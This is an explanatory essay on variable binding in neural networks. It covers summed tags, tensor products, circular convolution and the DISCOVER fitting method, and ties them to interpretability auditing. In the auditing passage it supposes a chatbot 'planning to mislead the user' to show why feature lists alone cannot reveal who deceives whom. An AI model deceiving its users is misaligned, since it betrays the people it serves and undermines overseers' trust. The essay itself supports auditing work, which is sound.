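# How neural networks bind variables to values, and what this means for auditing them

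## What variable binding is and why it is hard for a network

"Alice distrusts Bob" and "Bob distrusts Alice" contain the same three words but describe different situations. Variable binding means recording which value goes with which variable. In these sentences, the variables are the agent (the one who distrusts) and the patient (the one who is distrusted), and the values are Alice and Bob. A conventional computer program binds a value to a variable by writing it to a memory location that stands for that variable. A neural network computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and in most networks nobody has reserved particular numbers for the agent or the patient. The numbers must still encode who distrusts whom, and researchers disagree about how trained networks do this.

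The item in such a pair is the filler (Alice), and the position or variable it occupies is the role (agent). Unbinding reverses binding by recovering the filler of a given role from a vector that stores several pairs. A network needs both operations because, after reading "Alice distrusts Bob", it may have to answer "Whom does Alice distrust?" a thousand words later, which requires recovering Bob from whatever code it used.

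### What addition throws away

The simplest way to store several items in one vector is to give each item a vector of its own and add them up. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a network represents Alice as [2, 1], distrusts as [0, 3] and Bob as [1, −1]. Then "Alice distrusts Bob" becomes

[2, 1] + [0, 3] + [1, −1] = [3, 3]

and "Bob distrusts Alice" becomes

[1, −1] + [0, 3] + [2, 1] = [3, 3].

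The two codes are identical, so no later stage of the network can separate them. Longer vectors would not help, because addition gives the same total in any order.

The same problem arises outside language. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that 4−7 differs from 7−4, and "if P, then Q" from "if Q, then P". Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, note that adding a "duck vector" to a "capybara vector" gives a sum that fits a duck perched on a capybara exactly as well as a capybara perched on a duck.

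This crude code matters because it resembles the working assumption of much current research on the insides of AI systems. The linear representation hypothesis, as McCoy and colleagues state it, holds that each vector inside a network encodes a set of concepts c₁, c₂, …, cₙ and is the sum of their individual vectors, e(c₁) + e(c₂) + … + e(cₙ). Other versions weight each term, for example by how strongly the concept is present. The hypothesis has a good record. It provides a rationale for several popular methods for reading networks, and in one well-known case researchers isolated a component for the Golden Gate Bridge in a language model and amplified it, after which the model kept bringing up the bridge.

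The formula does not specify what counts as a concept. If the concepts are "Alice", "distrust" and "Bob", the sum loses the roles. Concepts such as "Alice as agent" and "Bob as patient" would preserve them, but the network would then need a separate vector for every combination of item and role. McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models do this, because the vocabulary of concepts would have to be very large. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with binding but does not explain it.

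### Two meanings of "superposition"

The word "superposition" causes a lot of confusion because two research traditions use it differently. In cognitive science, it means summation, or storing several items in one vector by adding their vectors, as in the example above.

In recent work on language models, superposition means that a network uses more feature directions than it has dimensions, a feature being any property that the network represents with a direction of its own. The name for this below is feature superposition. Wattenberg and Viégas write a representation as

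x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ,

where each v is a vector of length one that stands for a feature and each a is the strength of that feature. The vector x has n entries, and m may be larger than n. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. To read off the strength of feature i, one takes the inner product of x with vᵢ (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the results). This returns aᵢ plus a small error for every other active feature whose direction is not quite perpendicular to vᵢ. If only a few features are active at a time, the errors stay small and the scheme works.

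Both ideas involve adding vectors, but they cause different problems. Feature superposition produces noise, which can be lower in a wider network with the same features. Summing item vectors loses the information about which item fills which role, whatever the network's width and even if the vectors are exactly perpendicular. Tools that cleanly separated every feature in a model would deal with feature superposition, but an auditor using them could still be unable to tell who distrusts whom.

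### How the problem came up

Neuroscientists described this problem before language models existed. In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, von der Malsburg (1981) attributed the problems of the standard brain theory of the time to its lack of a way to express relations between active cells, such as the fact that they represent parts of the same object. His later review, *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, gives an example from Frank Rosenblatt, who built early neural networks. A visual system has four neurons. One responds to a triangle anywhere in view, one to a square anywhere, one to any object in the upper half of the visual field and one to any object in the lower half. An output neuron is supposed to detect a square in the upper half, so it fires when the "square" and "upper" neurons are both active. When the system is shown a triangle above a square, all four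 neurons respond, and the output neuron fires even though the square is in the lower half. People make similar mistakes when they have too little time to look. Von der Malsburg called the underlying failure, in which the features of several objects fuse into one indistinct whole, the "superposition catastrophe" (superposition in the sense of summation).

One could add a neuron for "square in the upper half". That works for four features, but the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of neurons, and new scenes keep producing new combinations. Von der Malsburg proposed that neurons responding to the same object fire in synchrony, within fractions of a second, while neurons responding to different objects do not. Transformers have no firing times, so this proposal does not carry over directly to language models, but they still face the binding problem. Von der Malsburg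 notes that variable binding in logic and rule-based systems is a special case of this wider problem and is the source of its name.

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn moved the argument from vision to thought in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which attacked connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. Their main evidence was what they called systematicity. A native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John, whereas someone who learned English by memorising a phrase book might know only one of the two sentences. The obvious explanation for the native speaker's ability is that both sentences, and the thoughts behind them, consist of the same parts in different arrangements. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that mental representations have constituents, as sentences do, and that connectionist models lacked them.

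Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered a solution that some connectionists had suggested, and their objection still applies to language models. In this scheme, a network represents "John loves Mary" as the set of features John-as-agent, loves, and Mary-as-patient. The labels record who loves whom, so the order of the features doesn't matter. But if the network also believes that Bill hates Sally, the set becomes John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient, Bill-as-agent, hates, and Sally-as-patient. The same set represents the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary, because "Mary-as-patient" doesn't specify whether Mary is loved or hated. Larger features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would fix this, but the network would then need roughly as many features as the language has sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about as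 many well-formed twenty-word sentences as the universe has had seconds.

Their second objection again concerns systematicity. If "John-as-agent" has no internal parts, it is no more related to "John-as-patient" than to "has a handle", and nothing explains why anyone who can think of John in one role can also think of him in the other.

The objection that systematicity goes unexplained applies only to features without parts. The objection that two beliefs can get mixed up also applies to codes with parts, if their only roles are "agent" and "patient". However such a code joins fillers to roles, a vector that holds two agents and two patients doesn't record which agent goes with which patient.

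Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that one can build a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, out of a network, so they did not claim that networks are incapable of structured representation. They objected that such a network would only implement a symbolic system, and that connectionism would then add nothing of its own to the theory of mind.

In their replies, connectionists looked for a middle way. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, says this work began as a response to the attack. Most networks of the time represented each variable with a register, a separate pool of units. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, had seven pools, one for each of seven neighbouring letters. Smolensky wanted both the variable and its value to be patterns spread over all the units, and proposed binding them by multiplication,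 using the tensor product. Others proposed further models. Niklasson and van Gelder, in *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), list half a dozen and observe that it was generally unclear whether any of them met the challenge.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an objection that Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin made in 1990, and the replies to it. They argued that one can train a network to handle both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", or only one of them, so any systematicity it shows is a lucky accident. Several philosophers replied that the same holds for symbolic systems, because a programmer can write rules that accept one sentence and reject the other. That reply seems right, and it weakens the argument considerably. Neither networks nor symbolic systems guarantee systematicity, and what a system does with roles depends on its rules or training.

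In 1994 Robert Hadley proposed testing whether a network could handle "Mary loves John" if "Mary" had never been a subject in its training data. In 2018 João Loula, Marco Baroni and Brenden Lake trained networks on simple commands. The networks correctly interpreted "jump around right", a phrase absent from their training, but did very badly on commands longer than those they had trained on. Current language models routinely handle sentences with the subject and object swapped, so the question now is how trained networks bind variables, rather than whether networks can do it at all.

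### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. Each layer reads these vectors and adds to them, and the running total at a position is called its residual stream.

Within a layer, one component works on each position separately, and another, attention, moves information between positions. Attention works like a lookup by similarity. From its residual stream, each position computes three shorter vectors:

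- a query, which acts as a description of what the position is looking for;
- a key, which acts as a description of what the position offers;
- a value, which is the content that other positions will receive if they match.

The network takes the inner product of the query at one position with the key at that position and at each earlier one, then converts these scores into positive weights that sum to one. It takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by one more matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the query's position. If one key matches far better than the rest, the effect is close to copying from that key's position. Each layer has many attention heads, which do such lookups in parallel, each with its own matrices.

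This design changes the binding problem but does not remove it. As long as Alice and Bob occupy separate token positions, their vectors do not mix, and the network can in principle tell them apart by position. But a language model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, where attention delivers a weighted sum. If that vector receives information about both Alice and Bob, something must mark which is which. Wattenberg and Viégas note that attention offers one natural way to do this. The network could multiply Alice's vector by one matrix and Bob's by another before adding them, so that swapping the two people changes the total.

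### Three tools, and the auditor's problem

Researchers who study the inside of a model work with its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Three of their tools come up repeatedly.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, such as whether a text is about money. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information in an accessible form, but not that the network uses it.

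A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each direction and name it after what those texts have in common.

Activation patching means replacing or editing an activation while a network runs to see whether the output changes as predicted. For instance, McCoy and colleagues moved "clever" from the subject to the object in a network's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and found that the network behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

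Suppose an auditor runs a sparse autoencoder on a chatbot during a conversation and finds that the directions for "deceive" and "user" are both strongly active. The model may be planning to mislead the user. It may also have recognized that a scammer is deceiving the user, or be helping a user who has just admitted to lying to an employer, or be writing a story in which a character tricks the user of a website. A plain sum of concepts would contain the same two terms in every case, and a linear probe for "deceive" could fire on all of them. Other active directions might help the auditor guess (a strong "fiction" direction would suggest a story), but even a complete list of concepts doesn't show who is deceiving whom. Before reporting that the model intends to deceive the user, the auditor would have to find where the network records that the model is the deceiver and the user is the target.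 How to look for that record depends on which binding code the network uses.

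## Three classical binding schemes worked on one example

Researchers proposed most of the candidate codes for binding long before anyone trained a transformer, and the quickest way to see how the codes differ is to compute them by hand. Let

Alice = (1, 0), Bob = (0, 1), agent = (1, 0), patient = (0, 1).

The verb is the same in "Alice distrusts Bob" and "Bob distrusts Alice", so the calculations leave it out. "Alice distrusts Bob" becomes two pairs, Alice with agent and Bob with patient, while "Bob distrusts Alice" pairs Bob with agent and Alice with patient. All three schemes compute a code for each pair and add the codes. They differ in whether they combine the filler (Alice or Bob) with its role (agent or patient) by addition, the tensor product or circular convolution.

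### Summed tags

The cheapest scheme adds the role to the filler as a tag. For k pairs with fillers f₁, …, fₖ and roles r₁, …, rₖ, the code is

(f₁ + r₁) + (f₂ + r₂) + … + (fₖ + rₖ).

"Alice distrusts Bob" becomes

[(1, 0) + (1, 0)] + [(0, 1) + (0, 1)] = (2, 2)

and "Bob distrusts Alice" becomes

[(0, 1) + (1, 0)] + [(1, 0) + (0, 1)] = (2, 2).

The tags make no difference, because a sum doesn't depend on where the brackets go. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, gives the same example with coloured shapes, in which the sum for a red circle and a blue triangle equals the sum for a red triangle and a blue circle. The code needs only n numbers for any number of pairs, and a network could still use it to check whether Alice appears. But no unbinding step exists for two or more pairs, however long the vectors are.

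A single pair is easy to unbind, because subtracting the tag leaves the filler. Summed tags therefore work if each item keeps its own vector. The two-entry vectors above are too short for this, because "Bob as agent" and "Alice as patient" both equal (1, 1). Giving the tags their own entries solves that. Let Alice = (1, 0, 0, 0), Bob = (0, 1, 0, 0), agent = (0, 0, 1, 0) and patient = (0, 0, 0, 1). "Alice distrusts Bob" is now the two vectors (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), and "Bob distrusts Alice" is (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1).

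To find the agent, a network takes the vector with the largest inner product with the agent tag and subtracts the tag. For "Alice distrusts Bob" this gives (1, 0, 1, 0) − (0, 0, 1, 0), which is the vector for Alice. Recovery is exact as long as no two combinations of filler and tag have the same sum. Storing k pairs takes k vectors of length n instead of one, but the pairs cannot interfere because their vectors are never added together.

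A transformer has a separate vector at every token position, so it could use tags in this way. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss a class of such mechanisms, in which a relation may be readable only from several token vectors together. This works only while the vectors stay separate. If an attention head adds the two vectors with equal weights, the result is proportional to (1, 1, 1, 1) for both sentences, so its direction no longer distinguishes them.

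Binding by synchronised firing, which von der Malsburg proposed for the brain, separates the pairs in time. Four groups of neurons represent Alice, Bob, agent and patient. For "Alice distrusts Bob", the Alice and agent groups fire together, then the Bob and patient groups fire together, and the cycle repeats. For "Bob distrusts Alice", Bob fires with agent and Alice with patient. To unbind the agent, a later stage detects which person's neurons fire with the agent neurons. In vector terms, the network carries (1, 0, 1, 0) at one moment and (0, 1, 0, 1) at the next, so this is a summed-tag code with a time slot for each pair. Every pair uses the same neurons, so the code needs only n units, but all the pairs have to fit into one cycle without overlapping. If the timing slips and two slots merge, the activity is again (1, 1, 1, 1).

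### Tensor products

Smolensky replaced the addition of filler and role with multiplication. The tensor product f ⊗ r of a filler with n entries and a role with m entries is the n-by-m matrix of all products of an entry of f with an entry of r. The code for a whole structure is the sum

T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₖ ⊗ rₖ.

In the example, each pair puts a single 1 into a matrix of four cells, and the two sentences get different matrices.

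| Alice distrusts Bob | agent | patient |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 |

| Bob distrusts Alice | agent | patient |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 0 |

Unbinding multiplies the matrix by a vector u chosen for the role in question. Here u = (1, 0) picks out the agent column, which is (1, 0), or Alice, for "Alice distrusts Bob" and (0, 1), or Bob, for "Bob distrusts Alice". The general rule follows from a line of algebra. Multiplying f ⊗ r by u gives f times the inner product r · u, so

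Tu = (r₁ · u) f₁ + (r₂ · u) f₂ + … + (rₖ · u) fₖ.

If u has an inner product of 1 with the agent role and 0 with every other role, only the agent's filler remains. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, note that such a vector exists for every role if the roles are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Smolensky proved that unbinding is exact under that condition if each role has one filler, and the fillers can be any vectors.

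The role vectors do not have to be perpendicular. Suppose that patient is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). The matrix for "Alice distrusts Bob" then has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The right unbinding vector for the agent is (1, −0.75), because its inner product is 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matrix by this vector gives exactly (1, 0), which is Alice. If a network used the agent vector itself to unbind, it would get (1, 0.6), which is Alice plus 0.6 of Bob. Smolensky calls the unwanted part intrusion. For roles of equal length, its size is the cosine of the angle between them, so a network that gives two roles similar vectors will tend to confuse their fillers.

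Role vectors with m entries allow at most m linearly independent roles. With more roles than that, exact unbinding is generally impossible, but the code degrades gradually. For role vectors with random directions, Smolensky calculated that the expected intrusion of one role into another is about √(2/(π(m − 1))), and that the intrusions together match the correct filler in size once the code holds about √(π(m − 1)/2) + 1 pairs. For m = 1,000, that is about 40 pairs. Smolensky describes this estimate as very conservative, because it adds the absolute sizes of errors that partly cancel. If the fillers are nearly perpendicular and of equal length, the combined error for k pairs grows only as √((k − 1)/m), so with 40 pairs it is about a fifth of the length of the correct filler.

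The main drawback is size. If fillers and roles each have n entries, their tensor product has n², so vectors of length 1,000 need a million numbers. Nested sentences such as "Carol thinks that Alice distrusts Bob" need even more. One can encode this sentence by treating the matrix for the inner sentence as a filler and multiplying it by another role, but that takes n³ numbers, or a billion. A residual stream with a few thousand entries can therefore hold tensor products only if the fillers and roles are short or the network has compressed the products.

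Multiplication also doesn't solve Fodor and Pylyshyn's problem of two beliefs in one code. If Alice distrusts Bob and Carol distrusts Dave, unbinding the agent gives Alice plus Carol. More specific roles, which Smolensky describes for strings of letters, solve this. If Alice fills the role "distruster of Bob" and Carol the role "distruster of Dave", the code differs from the one for Alice distrusting Dave and Carol distrusting Bob. Such a role has parts of its own, and a network can build it as a tensor product too, but this multiplies the size of the code by n again.

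Smolensky also showed that most earlier network codes were special cases of the tensor product. NETtalk, for example, uses a separate pool of units for each letter position, which is a tensor product in which each role vector has a single 1. If the filler vectors also have a single 1, as in the Alice and Bob example, each unit stands for one role-filler pair. A network can compute the tensor product by having a binding unit for each combination of a filler unit and a role unit, which multiplies their activities. This is formally the same as Hebbian learning, in which the connection between two units strengthens in proportion to the product of their activities, except that binding units take the place of the connections.

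### Circular convolution

Plate wanted the code for a pair to be no longer than the code for an item, so that a whole sentence could serve as a filler in another sentence. Circular convolution achieves this by compressing the tensor product. It adds up the matrix along diagonals that wrap around at the edges, and each diagonal yields one number. With entries numbered from 0 to n − 1, and with numbering that starts again at 0 after n − 1,

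entry j of f ⊛ r = the sum over all k of f[j − k] × r[k].

For a 2-by-2 matrix, the first entry of the code is the sum of the main diagonal, and the second is the sum of the other diagonal. "Alice distrusts Bob" has 1 + 1 on the main diagonal and 0 + 0 on the other, so its code is (2, 0). The code for "Bob distrusts Alice" is (0, 2). The two sentences therefore have different codes, and each code uses two numbers where the tensor product used four.

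To unbind a role r from a code c, Plate uses circular correlation:

entry j of the result = the sum over all k of r[k] × c[k + j].

With the agent role (1, 0), this leaves the code unchanged, so "Alice distrusts Bob" returns (2, 0) and "Bob distrusts Alice" returns (0, 2). These are twice the vectors for Alice and Bob, respectively, so both answers point in the right direction.

However, the doubling is a sign of trouble. "Alice as agent" and "Bob as patient" have the same code, (1, 0), because their cells lie on the same diagonal. If a network stored only "Alice as agent" and then unbound the patient, it would get (0, 1), which is Bob, even though Bob was never stored. Some complete sentences also share a code. "Alice distrusts herself" and "Bob distrusts himself" both become (1, 1), although their tensor products differ. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because no linear map from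 four numbers to two can give every matrix a different code.

Plate's remedy is to use long random vectors. Each entry is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1/n, so the vectors have length close to 1 and are nearly perpendicular to one another. Collisions like the one between (1, 0) and (0, 1) are then very unlikely, but the compression makes retrieval noisy. Even with a single pair, correlation returns the filler plus a random vector of roughly the same length. With k pairs, the noise is about √k times as long as the filler.

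The noise is spread over all n directions, so only a small part of it points towards any particular item. The inner product of the result with the correct filler is close to 1, while with a wrong item it is close to 0, give or take about √(k/n). A separate store of all known items, usually called a clean-up memory, can therefore compare the noisy result with each item and return the best match. As Plate explains, the code holds enough information to tell which items went into it, but too little to rebuild their vectors exactly. Three pairs drawn from 1,024 possible items amount to about 60 bits, which 512 numbers can easily hold.

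A value can be recovered exactly without a clean-up memory in one special case, when its role is unitary and no other pair is stored with it. Plate calls a vector unitary if every component has magnitude 1 after a Fourier transform, which rewrites the vector in terms of frequencies. Correlation with a unitary role exactly undoes convolution with it, but any other stored pairs still add noise. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both unitary, so the errors in the small example came entirely from the other pair.

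Plate tested the scheme on six short sentences with vectors of length 512. Unbinding the agent from "Mark ate the fish" gave a match of 0.62 with Mark, 0.47 with John and 0.41 with Paul. John and Paul scored this high because Plate built all the names partly from shared features such as "person". Plate calculated that, with a randomly chosen set of vectors, the probability of correctly identifying Mark would be at least 0.996 if there were three other people and 0.984 if there were a hundred. "John ate" has no object, and unbinding the object from it gave no match above 0.07. "John saw the fish" and "The fish saw John" had a similarity of 0.33, on a scale where a sentence scores about 1 with itself, so swapping the participants changed the code.

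The same experiment also encoded a nested sentence, "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", in a vector of the same length, 512 numbers, but the margins were much thinner. When the eater was decoded in one step, Mark scored 0.27 and Paul 0.23. Recovering the inner sentence first, cleaning it up and then unbinding its agent gives a clearer answer but takes an extra step. Nesting also causes a problem because convolution ignores order, so f ⊛ r equals r ⊛ f. If two copies of the same relation sit inside a third, the agent of the object gets the same code as the object of the agent. Plate suggests shuffling the entries of one vector before convolving, which makes the order matter.

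### How many pairs fit

The capacity of circular convolution grows roughly in proportion to the length of the vectors. Plate fitted the formula

n ≈ 4.5 (k + 0.7) ln(m / (30q⁴)),

where m is now the number of known items and q is the probability of making any error at all when trying every cue against every candidate. For three pairs, 1,024 items and a 1% risk of error, this gives a length of about 365. Doubling the number of known items hardly changes the result, because m appears only inside the logarithm.

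Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020), in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, measured capacity directly for eleven systems of this kind. A vector symbolic architecture is any system that builds structures from vectors with fixed operations for binding, summing and unbinding. They drew random items from a store of 1,000, bound them into pairs, summed the pairs and tried to recover every item by unbinding. They also ran a simpler test in which they summed single items without binding them. For five of the systems, these are the shortest vectors that gave 99% accuracy:

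| Binding operation | 15 single items | 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Circular convolution, real numbers | 510 | 520 |
| Circular convolution, complex numbers of length one | 330 | 340 |
| Multiplication by a matrix for each role | 510 | 570 |
| Entry-by-entry multiplication, integers | 470 | 490 |
| Exclusive-or, binary numbers | 750 | 750 |

For circular convolution, binding raised the required length by only about 2 or 3%. Nearly all of the required length comes from adding fifteen pairs together, which any scheme that stores its pairs in one short vector has to do. The rows are not quite comparable, because a binary entry takes up far less memory than a real number. Plate's formula, applied slightly beyond the range for which Plate checked it, gives a length of about 1,550 for 15 pairs. This is three times the measured 520 because the formula uses a stricter standard, a 1% risk of any error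 at all, while the measurement allows one wrong item in a hundred.

Schlegel and colleagues did not include tensor products in the benchmark, but their size is easy to calculate. Fifteen linearly independent roles need role vectors of only 15 entries. With fillers of length 520, the code has 15 × 520 = 7,800 numbers, far more than 520 but far fewer than 520² = 270,400. The usual comparison of n² with n therefore overstates the advantage of convolution when there are few roles. The tensor product also recovers every filler exactly, including fillers that no clean-up memory contains. Plate concedes that matrix codes have higher capacity for plain pairs, and argues for convolution on the basis of nested structures, where each level of nesting multiplies the size of the tensor product.

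### How the schemes nest

Circular convolution is a tensor product followed by some addition, and the other schemes turn out to be related to the tensor product in a similar way. McCoy and colleagues use a more general form of the code,

W · vec(T) + b,

where vec(T) is the matrix T written out as one long list, W is a matrix that one may choose freely and b is a fixed vector. They note that all the major vector symbolic architectures are special cases of this form. Proofs for the schemes in this section need only b = 0 and a suitable choice of W, fillers and roles. Since W is linear, applying it to a sum of pairs gives the same result as applying it to each pair and then adding. It is therefore enough to show that W produces the right code for a single pair.

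Circular convolution uses the same fillers and roles. Entry j of f ⊛ r is the sum of the products f[a] × r[b] for which a + b equals j, counting with wrap-around. Each product is a cell of f ⊗ r, so row j of W has a 1 for each cell in that sum and a 0 for every other cell. In the example, with the cells listed row by row, the rows of W are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). W turns the list for "Alice distrusts Bob", (1, 0, 0, 1), into (2, 0), and the list for "Bob distrusts Alice", (0, 1, 1, 0), into (0, 2).

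Summed tags require an extra step, because a tensor product contains only products and the code needs f and r by themselves. We append a constant 1 to every vector, so Alice and agent become (1, 0, 1), and Bob and patient become (0, 1, 1). The tensor product of a lengthened filler and a lengthened role then contains the old matrix f ⊗ r in its upper left block, a copy of f in its last column (each entry of f times 1) and a copy of r in its last row. Let W add the copies of f and r and ignore everything else, which gives f + r. For "Alice distrusts Bob", the summed matrix has the rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). For "Bob distrusts Alice", the rows are (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 2). The two matrices differ only in the upper left block, which W ignores, so both sentences end up as (2, 2).

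The remaining case is a code built from atomic pair features, in which "Alice as agent" has a direction of its own that need not resemble the direction for "Alice as patient". If each filler and each role has a one-hot vector, with a single 1 in a place reserved for it, then the tensor product of a filler and a role has a single 1 in a cell that belongs to that pair alone. Multiplying by W gives the column of W for that cell, which can be any vector. Suppose the four columns, which follow no pattern, are (3, 1) for "Alice as agent", (0, 4) for "Alice as patient", (−1, 2) for "Bob as agent" and (2, −2) for "Bob as patient". Adding the columns for the two pairs in each sentence gives (5, −1) for "Alice distrusts Bob" and (−1, 6) for "Bob distrusts Alice".

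This last construction covers much more than atomic features. It fits any code that assigns a fixed vector to each filler-role pair and adds the vectors, with those vectors as the columns of W. The general form can therefore fit every such code if the filler and role vectors can be any length, so a close fit does not by itself show which scheme a network uses. The form is more restrictive when the vectors are short. With 10,000 fillers and 10 roles there are 100,000 pairs, but filler vectors of length 50 and role vectors of length 10 give W only 500 columns. The codes for all the pairs must then be built from those 500 columns, which rules out most arbitrary assignments.

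The relation runs in one direction only, since nothing can restore the matrix cells that circular convolution has added together. Some codes lie partly or wholly outside the family. Several of the systems that Schlegel and colleagues compared round or rescale the sum afterwards, for example by turning it back into zeros and ones, which no linear map can do. If the code for one pair depends on which other pairs are present, the total is not a sum of fixed vectors. And when a network keeps Alice and Bob at separate token positions, each vector may fit the general form, but some of the information about who distrusts whom may lie in which position holds which vector, and the formula for a single vector leaves that out.

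## The view that networks learn tensor products

Smolensky presented the tensor product in 1990 as a code that a theorist could build into a network. McCoy and colleagues make the stronger claim that ordinary networks learn this kind of code in training, although nobody designed them to use it. They expect a trained network's vectors to fit the general form from the last section, W · vec(T) + b, where T is the sum of the filler-role products. W, b and the vectors for the fillers and roles must stay the same for every input. The code for "Alice distrusts Bob" would then be a constant plus one fixed contribution each for Alice as subject, "distrusts" as verb and Bob as object. McCoy and colleagues test this with a method called DISCOVER, short for "dissecting compositionality in vector representations".

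### How DISCOVER works

Their worked example is a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time. It learns to reverse lists of one to six letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. Its encoder turns the list into a vector of 64 numbers, and its decoder writes the reversed list from this vector alone. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies, and all ten reversed every list in a test set not used in training. The 64 numbers must therefore record both the letters and their order. DISCOVER looks for the code in four steps.

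1. The experimenter decides what the fillers and roles are. Here the fillers are the letters, and the roles could be "first", "second", "third" and so on.
2. A fitting program computes the formula for thousands of lists and adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the results are as close as possible to the encoder's real vectors. Each filler and role vector has 20 entries, so their tensor product has 400, and W reduces these to 64.
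3. The experimenter removes the encoder and gives the decoder the fitted vectors instead, without any further training.
4. The score, called approximation accuracy, is the share of new lists for which the decoder still writes the whole output correctly.

The substitution in step 3 is needed because a fitted vector can be close to the real one and still lack something the decoder relies on.

The roles are less obvious than the fillers, so McCoy and colleagues tried five role schemes. For the list Q M Z C, these assign the following roles:

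| Scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| Bidirectional | first and fourth from last | second and third from last | third and second from last | fourth and last |
| Neighbours | between the start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and the end |
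| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

With bidirectional roles, approximation accuracy was at least 99.98% for each of the ten networks. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, but left-to-right roles and the bag of words did badly. This makes sense for reversal, where the decoder has to start with the last letter. A left-to-right code represents a Z in third place the same way whether or not the list ends there.

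The fit could easily have failed, because the formula allows only a narrow class of codes. With left-to-right roles, for example, the codes have to satisfy

code(Q M Z) − code(Q S) + code(V S) = code(V M Z),

since "Q first" and "S second" cancel out. If a network counts from the end instead, Q is third from last in one list and second from last in the other, so its contributions don't cancel. A recurrent network applies nonlinear functions at every step, and nothing in its design forces its vectors to obey any equation of this sort.

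### The roles depend on the task

The method dates from McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, who applied it to recurrent networks that processed lists of digits. Besides copying and reversing, the tasks included interleaving (taking digits alternately from the two ends of the list) and sorting. These are the shares of outputs that remained correct after the substitution:

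| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Neighbours | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Reversing | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Interleaving | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Sorting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

A bag of words works only for sorting, the only one of these tasks in which the order of the input doesn't matter. These networks seem to record structure only when it helps with their task. The method clearly failed on a network that read its input in both directions. None of the role schemes fitted that network, although it had learned its task to only 83% accuracy.

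In 2026, McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with letters and four kinds of network, including transformers. Bidirectional roles worked in all twelve combinations of network and task, with average accuracy of at least 0.973. The result for the standard transformer is weaker evidence than it looks, because this network has a separate vector for each letter and the researchers fitted each vector with a single role-filler pair. A summed tag would work there too, and this transformer does add a position vector to each letter's vector at its input. McCoy and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and built a "bottleneck" transformer whose decoder can see only the vector at the first position. That vector has to hold the whole list, and bidirectional roles also fitted it.

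In 2018, McCoy and colleagues also examined four sentence encoders, networks that turn a natural sentence into one vector, and found less evidence of structure. They trained classifiers on the real vectors for four tasks, then gave the classifiers vectors fitted to approximate the real ones and counted how often the decisions agreed. On three tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews, a bag of words did about as well as any structured scheme. On the fourth, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, structure sometimes helped. For one encoder, agreement rose from 58% with a bag of words to 76% with roles based on the sentence's grammatical tree. The researchers suspected that the encoders had learned little about structure because their training tasks hardly required it.

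A poor fit may also mean that the experimenter chose the wrong roles. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, studied a recurrent network that translates commands such as "jump left after walk twice" into sequences of actions. Their best hand-designed role scheme was only 44% accurate. They then let a second network assign the roles, from a set of 50, and accuracy rose to 94.83%. When they worked out what these roles meant, they found a scheme that an experimenter would be very unlikely to guess in advance. One role went only to the word "and", and another occurred only in commands that contained "after". Others marked positions within each half of a command, so that the last word before "after" always had role 8 and the last word of the whole command had role 46.

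### Full stops in seven language models

A language model has no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues used the vector at the full stop, the first position where information about the whole sentence is available. They examined five layers in each of seven models, the largest being Gemma-3-27b. Language models don't normally have to reproduce a sentence from the vector at its full stop, so they trained new decoders to do this, then gave the decoders fitted vectors in place of the real ones.

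For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", three roles (subject, verb and object) gave a perfect fit. For lists of three to five nouns, bidirectional roles did about as well as the real vectors. For more complex sentences, with features such as passives and subordinate clauses, bidirectional roles, which are based on a word's place in the sentence, fit clearly better than roles based on its grammatical function. They still fit better when the researchers trained the decoders to produce a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence itself.

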